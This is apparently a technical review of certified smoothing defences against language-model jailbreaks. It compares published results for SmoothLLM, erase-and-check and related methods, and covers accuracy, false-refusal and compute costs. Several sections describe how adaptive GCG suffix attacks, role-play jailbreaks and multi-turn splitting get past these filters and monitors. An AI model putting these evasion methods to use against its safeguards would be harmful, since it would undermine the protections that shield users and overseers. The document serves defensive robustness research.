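Delattre and colleagues optimised their attacks against the smoothed detector itself. Most tests of smoothing defences are easier to pass, because researchers generate suffixes on an undefended model and then replay them against the defended one. These suffixes were not optimised to work under the noise, so their failure is weak evidence that the defence would stop an attacker who knows about it.

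Chen and colleagues tested suffix attacks on a Llama 3 model behind a perplexity filter. After 100 rounds of search, suffixes optimised on the model alone succeeded on 8% of requests, while those optimised on the model and filter together succeeded on 88%. With up to 500 rounds, their success rate reached 99.3%. A small error in the evaluation can also make a defence look stronger than it is. When the search and the final test split the same suffix into tokens differently, which a single extra space can cause, the success rate after 100 rounds was only 9.3%.

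Their main experiment used 50 AdvBench requests and 20-token suffixes. The table gives the share of answers that were refusals. The number before each arrow is for a black-box attacker, who optimised the suffix on the undefended model. The number after the arrow is for a white-box attacker, who optimised the suffix on the whole defended system.

| Defence | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
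| Perplexity filter | 98% → 0% | 70% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Examples of refusals in the prompt | 96% → 0% | 94% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Reminder to behave responsibly | 86% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 98% → 0% |
| Optimised protective text | 86% → 0% | 98% → 2% | 100% → 0% |
| Random token replacement | 92% → 82% | 100% → 86% | 100% → 82% |
| Random masking | 86% → 86% | 100% → 88% | 100% → 80% |
| SmoothLLM | not listed → 62% | not listed → 68% | not listed → 64% |

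Random replacement and masking each changed about a quarter of the tokens, and a denoiser then repaired the text. When the attacker knew the defence, refusal rates fell by 70 to 100 percentage points for the four deterministic defences, but by at most 20 points for replacement and masking.

Chen and colleagues regard the figures for the randomised defences as loose upper bounds on robustness, and they give two reasons. The first is that a 20-token suffix can hold an instruction to refuse. This does not fit the experiment well, because the test counts a refusal as robust. The second reason, that noise obstructs the attacker's search, is more convincing.

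### How noise hides a successful attack

GCG keeps the candidate with the lowest loss at each step. If the defence draws fresh noise for every trial, GCG may choose a candidate only because its noise happened to be mild. Suppose the best candidate really lowers the loss by 0.01, but the noise typically shifts each measurement by 0.1. To detect the improvement at two standard errors, the attacker has to average about 800 noisy copies of each candidate, which raises GCG's usual 256,000 trials to about 205 million. With fewer trials, the search can fail to make progress even though a successful suffix exists.

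A search that requires a lot of computation is an obstacle for many attackers, but it does not prove that a defence is robust. Nasr and colleagues accept defences that, like encryption, would take more computation to break than current technology can provide, but not ones that a cluster of ordinary processors could break in a day.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, warns that a huge number of possible random choices may not make an attack much harder, because an input that works for a moderate number of them will often work for new ones too. It also recommends checking that the attack succeeds when the noise is held fixed. If the attack fails even then, it is probably faulty. If it succeeds, the tester can gradually restore the noise and confirm that the success rate falls. For the randomised defences in the table, this check would help to separate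 the effect of the noise from faults in the attack.

Randomness can also help an attacker who sends a prompt repeatedly, as with an erase-and-check filter that samples its answers. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) reports that randomness can directly increase vulnerability to repeated attempts and is often unnecessary for robustness. It recommends avoiding randomness where possible, but most smoothing certificates depend on it. A defender could derive the noise from the prompt so that resending the same text gives the same result, but changing a comma would produce a new draw of the noise. A vote over many copies is safer if the certificate has a wide margin, because the vote will then almost never give the wrong result.

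### Direct attacks on SmoothLLM

Robey and colleagues tried to attack their own defence, SmoothLLM. They first proved that its output is not a differentiable function of the prompt, and concluded that GCG cannot attack it directly. They then looked for a differentiable substitute. Averaging the gradients over copies with changed characters failed because those changes altered the number of tokens, which gave the gradients different dimensions. They settled on a substitute that changes whole tokens, and only in the suffix.

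Suffixes optimised on this substitute were no more successful than ordinary GCG suffixes against the real SmoothLLM with ten copies. However, they had been optimised to withstand changes to tokens in the suffix, while SmoothLLM changes characters throughout the prompt. Changing one character can split a word into several unfamiliar tokens, so a suffix that withstands token changes may not withstand character changes.

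In Chen and colleagues' white-box tests of SmoothLLM, between 32% and 38% of answers contained no refusal phrase, whereas Robey and colleagues had originally reported attack success rates below 1%. But Chen and colleagues describe the randomised defences as answering a single noisy copy of the prompt, without the vote used in the original test. If every attacked prompt had a 38% chance of success on each copy, a vote over ten copies would let about 13% through. The rate would be higher if the successes came from a few prompts that worked on nearly every copy.

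The results are also uncertain because the judge only checks for refusal phrases, so some of the 32% to 38% may be harmless complaints about garbled text. It is therefore unclear how often a strong white-box attack would succeed against the full defence, and the original figure of below 1% applies only to the attacks tested at the time.

Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences, none of which uses smoothing, but their results show how much more often attacks can succeed in a strong test than in a weak one. Against two defences that mark or repeat trusted text, a fixed set of attacks had success rates as low as 1%, while an adaptive search succeeded over 95% of the time. Against MELON, which compares two runs of a model to detect hidden instructions, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge of it.

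Four of the 12 were stand-alone detectors, the kind of model that most smoothing certificates would use as a base. The search got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. In these tests the attacker could see the detector's confidence score. Many of the successful texts looked like routine office instructions, so a detector could not have flagged them without also flagging many harmless messages.

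Human attackers were even more successful than the automated search. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who together succeeded in every scenario of a selected subset, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. Testing only with GCG, even an adaptive version, therefore leaves out attackers who may be more capable.

### Fluent jailbreaks

A jailbreak that doesn't rely on a fragile string may succeed even if the attacker doesn't know the defence. Chen and colleagues' black-box tests included an in-context attack, which puts five examples of a model complying with harmful requests before the actual request. Vicuna refused 66% of these prompts without a defence, but only 16% with random replacement and 30% with random masking. The same two defences had raised its refusals of ordinary GCG prompts from 0% to 98%. On Llama 3, refusals of the in-context attack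 fell from 86% to 73% with replacement and 69% with masking, while Llama 2 refused every prompt with or without a defence.

One possible explanation is that the noise removes words that would have triggered a refusal, while the pattern of compliance survives because the prompt repeats it five times. The phrase-matching judge may also have counted some confused answers as successes.

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, divides attacks into five groups: prompts written by people, prompts found by optimisation, prompts generated by another language model, requests with disguised wording, and attacks spread over several messages. GCG belongs to the second group, which also includes methods that produce readable text. Certificates designed around an added string therefore address only part of one group.

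Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy tested fluent attacks more broadly in *Breaking the Assumptions*, their 2026 audit. They call a jailbreak semantic if it reads as ordinary text and can't be neutralised by removing a compact string. Typical examples use role-play or a hypothetical scenario. They collected 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and tested them on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The attacks were non-adaptive, meaning that nobody adjusted the prompts to a defence. They used Llama Guard 3 to classify the answers, and three people checked a subset of its labels.

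The table shows attack success rates. The other four models are Gemma 4, DeepSeek-R1, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6.

| Defence | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Mean of the other four | Mean of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 56% | 0% | 13.33% |
| SmoothLLM | 38% | 49% | 1% | 15.17% |
| Erase-and-check | 20% | 43% | 4% | 13.16% |
| Self-denoising | 36% | 28% | 0% | 10.66% |
| SemanticSmooth | 32% | 62.5% | 0.4% | 16.00% |

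None of the four defended means differs significantly from the undefended mean in a standard two-proportion test. Without a defence, four of the models already refused every prompt, so the evidence about benefits comes only from Phi-4 and Granite. Between these two, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of defence, since Phi-4 without a defence did better than Granite with any of them.

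### When a defence raises the success rate

The audit also covered a perplexity filter, bringing the total to 30 combinations of model and defence. The attack success rate was higher than without a defence in 11 of them. Pratap and his co-authors attribute the increases on the four resistant models entirely to the defences, but some must have another cause. Five of the 11 increases occurred with erase-and-check or the perplexity filter, which can only block a prompt or pass it on unchanged, so neither should be able to make a model answer a prompt it would otherwise refuse.

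Yet DeepSeek's rate rose from 0% to 11% with erase-and-check. The model may have sampled different answers in the two runs, the judge may have made mistakes, or the experiment may have let the model answer shortened prompts. Any of these could also have affected the other results.

The increase on Phi-4 with SmoothLLM, from 24 successes to 38, is the clearest case of possible harm. Its p-value is about 0.03, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about three times in 100. One such result would not be surprising among 30 comparisons, and the audit does not correct for this. The test also treats the two conditions as independent samples, although both used the same 100 prompts. It would be better to count how many prompts changed from refusal to compliance and how many changed the other way.

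The increase could still be real. Pratap and his co-authors suggest that changing characters leaves the meaning of a role-play prompt intact but makes it look less like the text the model learned to refuse. A model that was already close to complying might then comply. They predict that more noise would widen the gap on such models, but have not tested this. They also suggest that SemanticSmooth's paraphrases sometimes put the request in a form that safety training did not cover. The increases with SemanticSmooth on Phi-4 and Granite are small enough to be due to chance.

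Voting alone can also raise the attack success rate, because it amplifies whichever response is more common. With ten copies, a harmful prompt that the model answers 70% of the time gets through 85% of the time, while one that it answers 30% of the time gets through only 5%. Whether voting helps overall depends on how many harmful prompts the model answers more than half the time and how many it answers less than half the time.

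Self-denoising had the largest effect in either direction, halving the attack success rate on Granite from 56% to 28%. The drop is very unlikely to be due to chance, although 43 of the 600 runs with this defence ended in errors and are excluded from its rates. On Phi-4 the rate rose from 24% to 36%. The audit's explanation is that masking 30% of a role-play prompt sometimes removes enough of the story to weaken the prompt, but more often the model reconstructs the story from what is left.

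The result for erase-and-check is harder to interpret. The attack success rate was 13.16% whether the procedure deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. The 50% limit averaged 198 tokens. In each of the 1,800 records, the shortened versions were either all safe or all unsafe. The audit counts 91 successful jailbreaks among the all-unsafe records as missed by the defence.

Under Kumar and colleagues' rule, however, one flagged version is enough to block a prompt. If "unsafe" means the filter flagged the text, the defence would have blocked all 91, and the success rate would be about 8.1% instead of 13.16%. If it means something else, the records do not show what the filter decided. Either way, these numbers are poor evidence that erase-and-check has no effect on semantic jailbreaks. They are better evidence about the attack, because cutting off the end of these prompts rarely changed how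 the system classified them.

Attacks spread over several messages were more successful. The audit split harmful tasks into four turns, each of which could look harmless, and used a monitor that checked the whole conversation after every turn. The average success rate was 42.10%, and the monitor raised no alarm in 87.9% of the successful attacks. DeepSeek, which had refused all 100 single prompts, failed in 75.7% of these conversations. The test included no smoothing defence, but a certificate for one harmful prompt would not apply to a conversation in which no single message is harmful.

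### Attacks outside the certified set

Defenders can reply that none of these failures refutes a valid certificate. The proof for erase-and-check requires a plain request with a few added tokens, and SmoothLLM's formula assumes a fragile suffix. A role-play prompt meets neither condition. Self-denoising and SemanticSmooth never had a certificate for jailbreaks, so the audit tests only the claim that these two methods work in practice. Pratap and his co-authors agree with defenders about the proofs, and describe a certificate as "silent" when an attack does not meet its assumptions.

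The reply is correct, but it also shows that the certificates cover little of the threat. The prompts in the audit averaged about 400 tokens, while a plain AdvBench request has about 15. Turning a plain request into one of these prompts takes hundreds of edits, and Chen and colleagues certified their GPT-4o detector against an average of about two substitutions. An attacker who can copy a working role-play prompt from a public forum doesn't need to stay within two edits of a plain request.

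A defender could still certify a role-play prompt directly if the base detector recognised it as harmful. The certificate would cover small changes to that prompt, such as a few replaced words, but not a new story that the detector failed to recognise. Protection against semantic jailbreaks therefore depends mainly on the detector's accuracy.

Deletion can catch more in some cases. The audit includes a long prompt about the survivors of a plane crash that contains a short, plain question about making an illegal drug. A filter that checked every continuous stretch of text would eventually check that question on its own, however long the surrounding story. For a 400-token prompt this would take 80,200 checks, and the filter would also block a harmless news article that quoted the same question.

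## Costs in clean accuracy, false refusals and computation

Checking 80,200 stretches of a single prompt would take a lot of computation, and blocking the news article would be a false refusal. All smoothing defences add computation and cause false refusals to some degree, and some also make ordinary answers worse. Whether they do depends on which text the model answers. SmoothLLM returns an answer to a noisy copy of the prompt, so the noise can make the answer worse. If a detector checks the noisy copies and the model answers the intact prompt, ordinary answers stay as good as before unless the detector wrongly blocks the prompt.

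### Answers to noisy prompts

Robey and colleagues tested SmoothLLM on three question sets with fixed answer options. PIQA asks which of two ways of doing an everyday task would work, OpenBookQA asks science questions with four options, and ToxiGen asks whether a statement is hateful. The table shows accuracy with swap noise and ten copies.

| Test | Guessing | Llama 2: no defence | 2% noise | 5% noise | Vicuna: no defence | 2% noise | 5% noise |
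|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 50% | 76.7% | 66.5% | 62.1% | 77.4% | 69.0% | 66.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 25% | 33.8% | 31.4% | 23.2% | 33.1% | 30.2% | 23.2% |
| ToxiGen | 50% | 51.6% | 49.8% | 46.0% | 52.9% | 50.3% | 48.7% |

On OpenBookQA, 5% noise removed all of both models' advantage over guessing. On PIQA, it removed more than half of Llama 2's advantage. On ToxiGen, both models were barely better than guessing even without the defence, so there was little advantage to remove. Robey and colleagues nonetheless describe the results on OpenBookQA and ToxiGen as particularly close to those without a defence.

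The example in the paper's main text shows a smaller drop, with Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA falling from 76.7% to 70.3% at 5% noise. That test used 20 copies and patch noise, which stopped fewer GCG attacks than swap noise did.

More copies improved these scores. With 5% swap noise, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA rose from 55.1% with two copies to 64.3% with 20. Returning one noisy answer at random would not raise accuracy in this way, so the experiments presumably took a vote over the answers themselves. Open-ended chat responses can't be combined by such a vote, so the two-copy figure may be a better estimate of the accuracy lost there. A vote between two copies, with ties broken at random, is no more accurate than a single copy.

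### Helpfulness across defences

Lin and colleagues compared several defences on InstructionFollow, the test called IFEval in the RESTA results. The test has 541 instructions with checkable requirements, and the table shows how often the models met them.

| Defence | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Qwen2.5 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1% | 36.6% | 61.6% | 63.2% |
| Perplexity filter | 37.7% | 36.2% | 61.0% | 62.5% |
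| Erase-and-check | 19.3% | 17.2% | 34.4% | 47.2% |
| SmoothLLM | 19.8% | 17.0% | 31.3% | 44.0% |
| SemanticSmooth, random | 25.2% | 21.3% | 42.5% | 52.2% |
| SemanticSmooth, learned | 35.4% | 30.9% | 56.2% | 58.7% |
| DR-Smoothing, random | 30.5% | 28.7% | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| DR-Smoothing, learned | 36.7% | 33.6% | 58.0% | 61.2% |

Lin and colleagues, who developed DR-Smoothing, found that it scored higher than every other defence in their comparison except the perplexity filter, which does little against fluent attacks. Its 1.3-point lead over SemanticSmooth on Vicuna, about seven instructions, could be due to chance, but it leads on all four models. Hase and colleagues independently found that SmoothLLM roughly halved Vicuna's score, which supports the figure given here.

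One of their examples shows how noise causes such losses. The instruction asked for a letter to a friend, entirely in lowercase, about going to vote. After noise affected a few words, including "all", Vicuna wrote a letter with ordinary capitals. After a rewriting step turned the noisy text into a clear request for "only lowercase letters", Vicuna complied.

It is less clear what the DR-Smoothing scores measure. As described, the defence answers the original prompt whenever the vote accepts it, so apart from random variation, accuracy can fall only when the vote refuses a harmless instruction. The version with random rewriting would then have refused about a fifth of the instructions that Vicuna normally gets right. In the example, however, Lin and colleagues score the answers to the noisy and rewritten prompts. If they did the same for the table, some of the losses come from worse answers,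 which answering the original prompt would avoid.

The results for erase-and-check have a similar problem. Kumar and colleagues' procedure never changes the prompt the model answers, so a halved score should mean the filter blocked about half the instructions. In their own tests, the filters passed at least 94% of safe prompts with up to 20 deletions from the end, although those prompts were short. A single filter would block the same instructions regardless of which model it protected, but the relative loss ranges from 25% on GPT-3.5 to 53% on Llama 2. Either each model acted as its own filter, or the models answered shortened prompts. Lin and colleagues attribute the loss to "disrupting the prompt", which suggests the prompts were shortened.

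### False refusals

Even a low rate of false refusals can matter, because most prompts are harmless. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and a detector passes 98% of harmless ones, as Kumar and colleagues' small classifier did at 20 deletions. The detector would block about 20 harmless prompts for every harmful one it received.

A certificate can make some false refusals unavoidable. In each of 50 harmful requests, Chen and colleagues marked the smallest set of tokens whose removal would take away the harmful meaning. A detector that judged meaning correctly could have a certified radius of at most one less than the size of that set. This limit averaged 2.12 edits, but a Llama 3 detector that used GPT-4o to fill in masked words had an average certified radius of 2.76. For at least some requests, the detector must therefore flag altered versions that are harmless under the annotation. Chen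 and colleagues explain that GPT-4o can reconstruct a harmful-looking request from the context after someone has changed the decisive words.

They chose their detection threshold to keep false alarms rare. They drew 100,000 noisy copies of each of a set of harmless prompts, and the detector flagged none. With 99% confidence, the chance of flagging a copy of any one of those prompts is at most

$$1 - 0.01^{1/100{,}000} \approx 0.000046$$

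which became the threshold. They note that this does not establish a false-alarm rate for new prompts, because they used the same prompts to choose the threshold.

A live system would probably have more trouble. Like Delattre and colleagues' meme detector, which has the same threshold, it would need about 65,000 copies of each prompt to catch borderline cases reliably, and it would have to block the prompt if even one copy were flagged. A harmless prompt that the detector flags in one of every 100,000 copies on average would then have a 48% chance of being blocked.

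### How many copies a certificate needs

Defences in use vote over far fewer copies. In the tests for *Breaking the Assumptions*, SmoothLLM used ten, and self-denoising and SemanticSmooth used seven each. The audit calculates what such small votes can establish. If all $n$ copies agree, the two-sided Clopper–Pearson bound on the winning share is

$$\underline{p_A} = \left(\frac{\alpha}{2}\right)^{1/n}$$

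At $\alpha = 0.05$, the lower confidence bound on the label's probability is 0.48 for five unanimous copies and 0.54 for six, so a defender needs at least six to show that the label has a majority. Five are enough under the one-sided bound that Cohen and colleagues use, which replaces $\alpha/2$ with $\alpha$. Seven copies give 0.59, and according to the audit, a unanimous vote of SemanticSmooth's seven copies would certify the result.

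But a bound above one half shows only that most random copies of this particular prompt receive the label. A radius of one edit or more requires a wider margin. For a long prompt with 80% of the tokens masked, the numbers are:

| Edits to certify | $p_A$ must exceed | Unanimous copies at $\alpha = 0.05$ | Unanimous copies at 99.9%, one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 11 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 25 | 46 |
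| 3 | 0.988 | 306 | 573 |

With ten copies, the bound is 0.69, which narrowly fails to certify robustness to one edit. No number of copies would be enough for SemanticSmooth, because the counting proof does not work with its rewriting step.

Real votes are rarely unanimous. If 95 of 100 copies receive the correct label, the two-sided bound is 0.887, which certifies two edits. If the true share is 95%, drawing more copies would not certify a third edit, because that requires 98.8%. Accuracy on masked text then limits the radius.

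Chen and colleagues drew a million copies of each harmful prompt because their method combines light noise with a threshold close to zero. With 10% of the tokens masked, certifying four edits requires a $p_A$ of at least 0.999946, and a defender needs about 85,000 unanimous copies to establish that at 99% confidence. A million was more than they needed. When they recalculated the bounds for smaller samples, assuming the same success rates, the mean radius stayed at 1.64 with 100,000 copies and fell to 1.39 with 10,000.

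### What an offline certificate says about a live vote

A defender can compute certificates once on a set of test prompts, then run the detector in deployment with fewer copies of each prompt. As with Cohen and colleagues' image classifier, the vote over these copies only estimates the certified decision, and the estimate is least reliable when the size of an attack is close to the certified radius.

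Suppose a detector masks 90% of the tokens in a long prompt and flags 90% of the copies of some harmful request. Under a majority vote the certified radius is four edits, because at least

$$0.9 - (1 - 0.9^4) = 0.556$$

of the copies remain flagged. If ties count as harmful, a live vote of ten blocks the unattacked request more than 99.9% of the time. After the worst possible attack with four edits, it blocks the request only about 75% of the time. An attacker who sends that prompt ten times would have a 94% chance of getting through at least once. A vote of 100 raises the blocking rate to 89%, and a vote of 1,000 to over 99.9%.

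The defender can instead require a wider margin offline. If at least 80% of the copies remain flagged after any attack within the radius, a vote of ten copies is right 99.4% of the time. Requiring this margin reduces the certified radius in this example from four edits to one. A system's certified radius should therefore be published with the number of copies the system uses in operation.

With Chen and colleagues' extreme threshold, a live system using ten copies might produce a flag only once in about 2,200 attempts at the edge of the certified radius. Raising the threshold to 0.1 would make ten copies more informative, but the mean certified radius at that threshold was zero.

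### Running time

Chen and colleagues' full set of certification experiments took about two weeks on eight H800 processors, or roughly 2,700 processor-hours. This computation is for evaluation, so it doesn't grow with the number of users, but changing the detector's model or instructions would require repeating it.

The time a live vote takes depends on how the system runs the copies. With swap noise, Robey and colleagues measured 3.7 seconds per prompt for two copies and 4.2 for ten on Vicuna, and 3.3 and 4.4 seconds on Llama 2. Lin and colleagues measured 0.7 seconds for one copy, 1.6 for two and 7.7 for ten. Robey and colleagues probably processed the copies in a batch, while Lin and colleagues' times are what one would expect from running them one after another. Batching shortens the wait, but the processor still has to do most of the extra computation, which leaves less capacity for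 other users on a busy server.

Lin and colleagues suggest using two copies when speed matters. With two copies and 5% noise, GCG succeeded on at most 1.0% of requests to Llama 2, compared with at most 0.8% with ten copies. Their theorem doesn't cover this setting, because with fewer than six copies it cannot guarantee the defence a 95% success rate even if the model refuses every copy.

Using two copies instead of ten may also cause more false refusals. The defence accepts a prompt only if the model answers more than half of the copies, so with two copies a single refusal blocks the prompt. If the model has an independent 10% chance of refusing each noisy copy of a harmless prompt, the defence blocks that prompt 19% of the time with two copies and 0.2% of the time with ten. The published comparison of the two settings covers attack success and running time, but not helpfulness.

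A detector can use much less computation than a vote over full answers, because it only has to produce a label. A language model's computation is roughly proportional to its number of parameters times the number of tokens it processes. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters reads a 200-token prompt and writes 300 tokens. Ten complete answers to noisy copies would take about ten times as much computation as one. A detector with one billion parameters could read ten copies using about 6% of the computation for one answer, and 100 copies using 57%. Reading 100,000 copies would take as much computation as 570 answers.

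Smaller models may handle damaged text badly. When Chen and colleagues used Vicuna or Llama 3 to repair the noisy prompts, every average certified radius was zero. Vicuna often repeated its instructions, and Llama 3 sometimes returned "(no output)". A denoiser trained for the task gave an average radius of 1.82 with masking. A small model therefore probably needs training on noisy text before it can reduce computation, and a separate repair step requires more computation for every noisy copy.

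Caching saves more computation for the suffix form of erase-and-check than for defences that add random noise. A model that reads from left to right can store its intermediate results and reuse them for another text with the same beginning. Random noise usually changes something early in the prompt, and the stored results can't be used beyond that point. In the suffix form of erase-and-check, every shortened version is the beginning of the full prompt, so nearly all the work can be reused. For a 1,000-token prompt with 21 checks, each ending in a 20-token question to the filter, reuse cuts the number of processed tokens from about 21,000 to 1,400. DistilBERT cannot save work this way because it reads text in both directions, but it is small enough that this matters less.

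### Evidence of use

All the measurements above come from research experiments. None of the four papers documents a provider using certified smoothing in a product, and it is unclear whether any provider does. Chen and colleagues write that their guarantees do not certify a whole deployed system, and recommend using them alongside attack testing, monitoring and human oversight.

*Breaking the Assumptions* is aimed at people who run open models on their own machines, without the moderation of commercial services. They can add a vote of ten without retraining the model. To get a certificate, they would also need to choose a noise level that supports one, measure the detector's votes at that level, and check how many harmless prompts are still accepted.
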